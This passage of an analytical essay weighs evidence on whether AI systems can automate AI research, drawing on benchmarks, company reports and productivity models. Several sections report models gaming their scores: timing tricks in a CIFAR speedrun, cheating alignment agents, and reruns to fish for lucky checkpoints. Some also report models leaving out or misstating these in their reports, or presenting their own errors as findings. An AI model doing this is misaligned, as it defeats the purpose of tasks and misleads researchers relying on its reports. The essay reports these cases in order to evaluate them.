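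A later test went better. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. After Sonnet 5 had spent about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full process, scores 72%.

### The CIFAR speedrun

The CIFAR speedrun requires a smaller discovery, and its result is harder to dispute. The goal is to train a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled pictures, to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one Nvidia A100 chip. The best public solution took 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts to beat it, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access.

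Fable 5 reduced the time to 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%, by training on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. People had long used this trick on a larger image dataset, but no public CIFAR solution included it. Fable found some form of it in four of its five attempts. The other two models could not improve on the 1.98-second solution. Opus 4.8 listed the same trick among its ideas, but wrongly concluded that existing solutions already used it.

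Fable's gain was 22%, rather than 7.6%, on the score it was trying to improve. Most of the difference came from specification gaming, which means raising the score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. Fable moved some of the data preparation to before the clock started, repeatedly submitted identical code in the hope of getting a faster machine, and added a 60-second pause before each timed run so that the chip could cool down. It seems to have distinguished real improvements from the rest, because its notes reserved the word "genuine" for changes to the training itself. It often used these tricks only after it had declared its work finished and received an automatic message to continue.

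People had to go through the code and rerun it 200 times to find out what Fable had achieved. The alignment agents behaved better, at least under supervision. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. The progress is real despite both kinds of gaming, but they make research harder to automate, because someone has to write a metric that an agent can't exploit or check the results afterwards. An agent training a leading model would have many more ways to cheat than it has in a two-second training run.

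### Sol and Luna

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own. An OpenAI researcher called Sol's instructions "fairly under-specified", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Sol had to find suitable training settings, choose the chips, start the training program and check that it was running properly.

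This work was narrower than an AI system designing its successor. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted them to a smaller model and ran the job. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks.

OpenAI published part of the prompt, with some passages blacked out. It also reported that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an internal index of AI research tasks. The Decoder doesn't mention whether people post-trained a version of Luna for comparison, or how often people had to step in. The case is good evidence that a model can run a real company's training process with little instruction, but weak evidence about whether a model can invent a better process, because Sol wasn't asked to do that.

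### What companies report about their own staff

Companies also publish figures on how much AI helps their researchers. These figures come from real work, which is an advantage over benchmarks. But the companies choose what to measure and release, and most of the figures count activity. For example, while OpenAI was testing Sol internally, its models' daily token output per researcher more than doubled from the previous peak. OpenAI acknowledged that such usage figures don't directly measure research progress.

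OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as coding and experimentation, because research has many other bottlenecks.

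A November follow-up under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where the agents' performance is uneven. The agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). By METR's definition, that puts their horizon on OpenAI's own work at roughly two to four hours, compared with a work week on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability and finds that estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

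Some of this gap may come from how each side measures human time. A researcher who knows the company's code may need three hours for a job that would take a skilled newcomer several days. Researchers may also do easy tasks themselves, or give agents instructions too vague for any benchmark. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain all of a 33-fold gap, so the internal figures deserve more weight in predicting when AI will take over a laboratory's work.

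The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from METR, an outside group that had access to Anthropic's internal information. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR wouldn't be surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that this means a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

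Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The doubling shows up on Epoch AI's capability index, which leans heavily on programming and mathematics. If Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in late 2025, as nostalgebraist suspects, its models would have improved faster on such an index even if AI hadn't helped with the research. METR guesses that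 AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, which leaves only about a fifth for other causes such as this one.

### How much of AI research looks like this?

These tasks mostly resemble engineering and running experiments, among the kinds of work that Owen's interviewees described. The alignment agents' work and the speedrun also involve some choosing of experiments, within a problem that people had already defined. None of the tasks involves setting a research agenda, and the scoring program removes most of the need to judge results. Chen and colleagues chose the ten behaviors themselves, and people read about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each candidate benchmark before accepting it. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

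Clark thinks that tasks that can be scored automatically cover most of what matters in AI research. He grants that AI systems can't yet come up with radical new ideas, but says AI advances mainly by making a working system larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. So he thinks systems that are good at engineering could keep improving themselves without much creativity, though more slowly. He puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

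If Patel's or Narayanan's argument is right, models should become very good at any work that developers can turn into a scored practice task, so the high scores reported here can't show that either sceptic is wrong. They do rule out the stronger sceptical view that models would fail even at well-specified research because the work takes too many steps.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on who will build the metrics. If AI systems could design good tests for new research problems, they could turn those problems into the kind of task they already do well. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

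AI systems are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while those of models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is too little evidence to extrapolate from, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

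## Does skill at checkable problems carry over to open-ended research?

No program can score open-ended research. The researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, notice when an approach has failed, and judge when the work is good enough to publish. Patel doubts that models trained on checkable problems will learn to do this, because they can't learn from experience as people do. Harth (2025) is also doubtful, because he thinks language models lack a faculty for judging their own long trains of thought (*≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, LessWrong). Most of the experiments that bear on these arguments date from the second half of 2026.

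### Learning from experience

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel doubts that models which can't learn from experience will discover how to build models that can. He uses robotics to illustrate the missing ability. Today's hardware is good enough, since people need very little practice to do useful work with robots by remote control. Software that learned like a person could control the robots instead. Because no such software exists, companies have to collect data in a thousand homes on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

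But people often build machines that do what they can't, as when engineers who couldn't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads built calculators. Patel's objection is more convincing as a claim about how research works. Someone who spends a year on training methods develops a sense of which results from small experiments will hold up in a large run, and never writes most of it down. A model with fixed parameters begins every project with only what it learned in training.

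In the best reply, a comment under the essay, a reader grants that agents learn poorly but thinks they could still speed up the people working on the problem. If continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, agents that do all the coding and are pretty good at analyzing experiments might compress the last 5 to 15 of those years into 1 to 3. Research would have to go about five times as fast as before, whereas METR estimates that Anthropic's will go about twice as fast in October 2026.

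The reader also suggests that a company's agents could learn as a group. They would find out from customers which skills the models lack, build practice tasks for those skills, and train the next version on them. Learning a skill might take 1,000 times as much data as a person needs, but tens of thousands of copies could collect the data at once. This doesn't work for skills that nobody can practice many times in parallel. The reader's example is winning a war. Very large training runs may be another, since no company can afford to do a thousand of them just to learn how they go wrong.

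Patel doesn't think the problem is permanent. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. So he and the reader disagree mostly about timing, especially about how much a system that can't learn can help the people trying to fix that flaw.

### Notes in place of memory

A third suggestion in the same comment is that models may not need to change their parameters to handle unfamiliar situations. With enough varied training, an agent might take notes and work things out as it goes. Sceptics reply that taking notes isn't the same as understanding, because everything a model carries from one step to the next comes from text it has read or written, and it loses what it worked out when that text is gone.

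Harth expands on this claim by pointing out that people are bad at long chains of explicit steps, yet do research that implicitly uses hundreds or thousands of them, because they pack the steps into concepts. GPT-4o could prove a theorem about abelian groups (a basic structure in algebra) in two sentences because the concepts it used already contained, by Harth's guess, 99% of the work. A researcher on a new problem has to create such concepts and then absorb them well enough to think with them. Harth doubts that a model can absorb them by changing only its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads, unless it has a very large context window. But he considers this a detail compared with the difficulty of coming up with good concepts.

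A concept can save work even if it isn't stored in the model's parameters. Once an agent has proved a lemma in Lean, every later step can cite it in one line. A company can also train its next model on what the previous one wrote. This argument is weaker for knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as a suspicion that a certain dataset gives misleading results.

Epoch AI has tested whether notes are enough in a simpler setting. In its EBR-bench, models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and can write down lessons for later attempts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve even after 30 attempts. Most people would expect to get better at a board game in 30 attempts, so this is decent evidence for Patel. It isn't clear whether the models wrote poor notes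 or failed to apply good ones, and better training could help with either. The large gain on ARC-AGI-3 from keeping a model's reasoning doesn't contradict this result, because that reasoning helped within a single game.

### Judging a long train of thought

Harth divides intellectual work into generating thoughts and assessing them. Generation is unconscious and produces the ideas that pop into someone's head. Assessment is deliberate, as when a person mulls over an idea and gradually realizes it's worse than it first seemed. He thinks the human brain has a separate component for each and that language models have only the one for generation. On this view, a model resembles a smart, well-read person who says the first thing that comes to mind.

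Chain of thought partly makes up for this, and Harth notes that o3 and DeepSeek's models also checked their conclusions and started again when they found a mistake. He accepts that this process could in principle do any sequential reasoning. But he guessed that in early 2025 these models could manage only about four dependent steps, though he admits the number was arbitrary. A person can make progress on a problem for ten years, so he expected human-level AI to take more than ten years, perhaps 15, even if progress continued smoothly. He acknowledged that sequential reasoning might turn out to be a single trick, in which case models could go from four steps to 1,000 in two years.

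Since then, progress has looked more like the jump than the smooth path. METR found that by September 2026 agents could finish tasks that take a person a work week. But those tasks mostly involve reasoning that a model can check as it goes, which is the kind Harth expected to improve first. He considers two other kinds harder: reasoning whose correctness is hard to verify, and inventing a concept that makes a problem easier to think about. Dietary fiber, for example, is a concept that groups many different molecules because the grouping is useful in nutrition. Harth thinks long research projects depend most on new concepts.

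Harth concedes that he doesn't properly justify his division of the mind. Even if he is right about the brain, a model may not need separate machinery. Reinforcement learning already rewards models for catching their own mistakes, and a developer can have a second copy of the model review the first one's work. Kirgis and colleagues tried this on real research questions.

### Two unpublished papers

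In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of each of two papers under submission to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. They then asked the original authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer because the original papers are not yet public, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

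The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to blind peer review, which is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

The first question was about the personas language models take on and how well developers can control them. The second was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tabular data was built to handle. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 of model credits, rented chips and full web access.

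The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty chip setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Eleven of the team's colleagues had made predictions about this beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Even so, the authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

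Both authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The main problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulties. The table shows the five failures that Kirgis and colleagues identified in the logs.

| Failure | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Misjudging the standard for publication | Rejecting hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presenting the weak negative results as findings |
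| Uncreative responses to problems | Answering criticism by adding caveats and narrowing the claims |
| Not backtracking | Giving up the most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changing approach after that |
| Poor awareness of resources | Leaving more than half of the model credits unspent, and in one case declaring the work complete seven hours before the deadline |
| Instruction drift | Exploring for 5 hours after planning 42, and exceeding the conference's page limit |

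A second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, reviewed the drafts. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, including that the agent had picked the personality traits by hand. This is some evidence that models can assess their own work, but the agents failed to act on the assessment. They treated the most serious objections much like the minor ones, and one author observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

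If AI reviews of research were reliable, developers could use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, and models could practice open-ended research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The copy was also too generous, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on this tool alone. It finds that compute is not the bottleneck, which fits with the unspent credits.

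The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team's leaders, including Narayanan, also say some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Neither bias explains the page limits, the unspent credits or the AI reviewer's rejections. The small sample is a bigger weakness. The colleagues' median guess was a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. At that rate, two rejections in a row would happen 49% of the time. The design also required a paper, so an agent that had found nothing couldn't say so and stop.

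Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their own setup had held the agents back. Sol found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, which left almost nothing for the writing.

### Rediscovering a published method

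InnovationEval is Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a training method, and a program can score the final product. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong existing post-training method. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

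On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. In a comparison at similar training times, it achieved 15%, and even this seems to have come from earlier methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Neither model's report made this clear. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention them. Both reports also described the new mechanisms in detail and said little about the existing work behind them. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no significant cheating of this kind in their agents, which gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may be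 that Fable 5 and Sol had a score to raise, though the two teams also used different models.

Epoch then tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had an easier task because they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper in a separate attempt. None of these models matched the original score. So part of the difficulty is getting a good idea to work, which takes persistence and the ability to tell a bad idea from a faulty implementation.

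The comparison sets a high standard for the models. Epoch picked SDPO after it had already succeeded, and most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours wouldn't invent anything as good. The result is strong evidence that these models can't reliably produce a notable new method, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes that comparison directly, and the best model comes out ahead. To measure how well a model chooses experiments and interprets their results, apart from how well it writes code, *TasteVal* splits the work between two agents. The model under test, called the researcher, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiment on one H100 chip and reports back. The researcher then plans the next one and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time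 or five days have passed.

The benchmark has eight secret tasks. In a published example that isn't one of the eight, the goal is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model predicts all nine as well as possible. The human baseline comes from 24 researchers who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each worked with the same coding agent but couldn't use AI to plan or interpret experiments. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

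The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours of chip time and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that average is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Older models scored much lower, with GPT-4 at 0.03, o1 at 0.07 and Opus 4.8 at 0.84. Opus 5.5's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

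Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months. The quality of their final results, relative to the expert's and regardless of compute, has doubled only every 14.6 months and is not accelerating. Models are therefore getting much faster at producing results an expert could reach, while the best results they can achieve are improving more slowly. For problems that nobody has solved, the trend in quality seems more important.

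Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the work was. They had a model sort 540 of the final submissions into four classes, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a component not found in the literature. None counted as an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. No human expert's submission did either; 72% combined known components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a component's structure. The tasks evidently don't require invention, at least not within 40 hours of chip time.

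Fable 5.1 was worse at interpreting experiments than at designing them. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually made one change at a time.

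A related skill is predicting an experiment's result, which saves researchers from having to run it. Given the earlier results from a run, models have closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030, a much slower trend than the one for the multiplier.

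TasteVal's tasks still give the researcher a score after each submission, so Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hide the score. The models were told that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score badly. With only four tasks, the drops aren't statistically significant. The human experts had also been able to see their scores, so the lower multipliers understate how well the models would do against people under equal conditions.

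### Choosing what to work on

In TasteVal, every researcher works on a problem that someone else chose. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests an earlier step in research, whether a model can tell a good proposal from a bad one. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed clearly and the researchers felt confident.

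Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking is not very reliable.

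Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are all among the 92, Fable 5 got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. This seems correctable, and they think future models could close the gap.

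It's also unclear how much a model should agree with these researchers. Before the discussions, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right about which project would work, and TASTE can't detect this because nobody carried out the proposals. TasteVal has the advantage of scoring what happened when someone ran the experiment.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions, a weakness they also show in machine learning. The two fields are far apart, but the weakness probably has related causes in both.

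### Ordinary work at a research group

Most research jobs consist of many smaller judgments, as in Patel's example of the biologist and her slides. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, while a task is ready for automation only when a model meets all of them.

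GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced data would have missed this error.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly the same score on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, so the index is a poor guide to this kind of work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

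These averages understate progress in one way, because Epoch removes tasks once models can do them. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. The Remote Labor Index is a broader test in which people judge whether an agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. By July 2026, Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which is still low but about double the rate of Opus 4.8.

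### How the results fit together

A model can beat experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal, but the agents in the shadow evaluations couldn't write a publishable paper. In TasteVal, researchers saw a score after every submission, so they knew which direction was better. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as progress, and they decided badly. Hiding the score in TasteVal roughly halved the models' efficiency, but if Opus 5.5 lost the same share, it would still be about level with the best expert. The lack of a score therefore probably explains only part of the agents' failure. The rest may come from work that TasteVal leaves out, such as framing the question and recognizing when to abandon a whole approach.

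The standards of comparison also differ. Each expert in TasteVal had at most five days and combined known methods. SDPO and the two NeurIPS papers were finished, original research, and the papers took months to produce. A model could easily beat the first standard and fall well short of the second, as many human researchers would.

Some of the gap comes from the age of the models. Opus 4.8, which ran the main shadow evaluations, was also below the expert level in TasteVal, and Opus 5.5 was 2.7 times as efficient. At the recent rate of doubling, that is a little over four months of progress. Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the model's failure in InnovationEval may also understate the capabilities Anthropic has. But model age doesn't explain the whole gap, since the strongest public models also fell short in Epoch's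 November test.

Models generally look worse when people judge them than when a program does. Bias in the human judges could explain some of this, but several of the models' mistakes don't depend on the judge's taste, such as reruns that exploit chance and a token limit that ruins a fifth of an experiment. Using a model as the judge also has problems. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic cites Claude's rising success rate on "open-ended" coding sessions as evidence of self-improvement, and that a language model decides what counts as success. If models prefer their own work to better human work, as Hong found, such rates may be too high.

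Some skill therefore does carry over. Designing the next experiment is a large part of research, and models trained mostly on checkable tasks have become very good at it when the goal is clear. The sixth premise holds only in a narrower form: models remain unreliable at choosing questions, interpreting surprising results and changing course. These tasks take up a small share of a researcher's hours, but Owen's interviewees considered them crucial.

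How long this will last depends heavily on which trend continues. Between October 2026 and March 2028, OpenAI's target date, a doubling every 3 months would make models about 50 times as efficient at reaching a given result. A doubling every 14.6 months would make their best results only about 2.2 times as good. The gain in efficiency would make research that people direct far cheaper, but a system that directs its own research probably needs more improvement in the best results.

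## Could partly automated research get past these limits?

The limits on text, reinforcement learning and computing power all depend on today's methods. Nesov's forecast of a text shortage assumes models will keep needing as much text as they do now, and Ord's millionfold estimate assumes reinforcement learning will stay as inefficient as it looked in 2025. A better method could make either assumption false. AI systems already do part of the research that might find such a method, so it matters how much they can speed up that research before the limits take hold, probably around 2030.

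### The work that AI doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law gives a first estimate. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

If AI speeds up 80% of the work in a 100-day project tenfold, those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 28 days and research runs about 3.6 times as fast. The table shows how this result changes with the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up.

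| Untouched share | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI doesn't speed up a fifth of the work, making its part another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 3.6x to 4.8x. Halving that fifth raises it to 5.3x without any faster AI. A laboratory would then gain more from a model that could judge results than from one that wrote code faster.

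Even speeding research up by a factor of 3.6 would matter a lot. The three years from 2027 to 2029 would produce as much research as almost 11 years at the old pace, which is longer than the time since Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017.

Amdahl's law assumes that research always needs its inputs in the same proportions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, tested this assumption against a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time coding and coding became instant, they could at most double their other work. With fixed proportions, they could then use at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase doesn't fit that assumption, unless much of the new code is worthless.

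Kwa's alternative assumes that code can partly replace other work, for example when a researcher tries ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If coding took half the time before AI, a researcher who produces eight times as much code is √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This figure stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 for a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work.

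The estimate's weak point is the code count, because AI may write more lines for the same function and people may ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write. The estimate falls to 1.8–2.1 after correcting for the extra lines, using a rough factor from an early-2025 experiment, and assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

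### Experiments need chips

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. A test that needs 1,000 chips for a week needs them no matter how quickly someone thought of it, and if every chip is already in use, more ideas only make the queue longer.

The "slow corporations" thought experiment tests how strict this bottleneck is by imagining less research time instead of more. Suppose a company has as much total computing as its rivals but has to use it all in a week, while they have a year. Almost everyone would expect the hurried company to discover less, because its staff couldn't learn from one experiment before launching the next. So progress must depend on time to think as well as on computing, and AI researchers that think 50 times as fast should speed it up. The gain could be smaller than the hurried company's loss, though, since extra thinking time may be worth less and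 less when the number of experiments stays fixed.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, puts rough numbers on this. It estimates the speed of algorithmic progress as

L^0.55 × E^0.45,

where L is how many times as fast the staff work at everything, including meetings and thinking, and E is how much compute they have for experiments compared with before. Doubling both doubles the speed. If staff work four times as fast with the same compute, algorithmic progress goes about 2.15 times as fast. The post attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, so overall progress goes about 1.75 times as fast.

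The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, with the rest for compute. The choice changes the result a lot, so the table applies the same method to all three values.

| Exponent for labor | Overall progress, staff 4 times as fast | Overall progress, staff 10 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 21 |
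| 0.55 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled would therefore imply that AI has made its staff much faster. Cotra infers that they work perhaps ten times as fast. Her figure is higher than the 5.3 in the table partly because she assumes that ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times. Cotra notes that working ten times as fast isn't the same as having ten times as many people, which would help much less.

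But the doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. With Redwood Research's exponents, a speedup of 1.4 requires staff to work only 2.4 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's figure. Public evidence can't settle whether staff are working closer to 2 or 10 times as fast. METR also found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but this is hard to check because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

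### Small tests and large models

Some sceptics think extra small experiments are worth even less than this formula suggests. Many tricks that work in a small model fail in a large one, and tricks that work separately may not work together. For example, one trick might need the model's internal values stored in a particular format, while another speeds up training by storing them in a different one. Someone who understands the whole system then has to drop one trick or redesign both. On this view, most of the value comes from large experiments chosen by a few senior researchers, so AI might double the pace of research but couldn't raise it tenfold.

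The same sceptics ask why companies that supposedly need more engineering haven't hired more engineers. The usual reply is that AI engineers who work around the clock at ten times human speed for little pay would be far more useful than anyone a company can hire. They also wouldn't take many chips away from experiments. Fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each writing 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time at $15 per million tokens, would have cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to one salary. Today's agents use far more tokens, so this reply is now weaker.

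METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already about where these sceptics would put the maximum. If the company's progress clearly accelerates beyond that in 2027, the sceptics' argument will be hard to defend.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies rapid AI progress at Forethought, illustrates a related problem with an invented example. A mixture of experts saves only about 10% of the compute in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A laboratory that tested the design only at the smaller size might reasonably discard it. And if training runs stopped growing, methods like this would stop becoming more valuable.

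Davidson asks whether better software could keep accelerating AI progress on fixed hardware, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. In many models the answer depends on

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input.

If r is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and progress slows.

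Estimates of r come from years in which training runs were growing, so they may include gains that came partly from scale, not just from better algorithms. In Davidson's illustration, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To predict progress on fixed hardware, the company should instead train a model with the new methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

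The growth in efficiency, measured in logarithms, falls by about a quarter, and so does r. An estimate of 1.2 would drop to 0.9, which turns acceleration into a slowdown, but an estimate of 2 would drop to 1.5, still well above the threshold.

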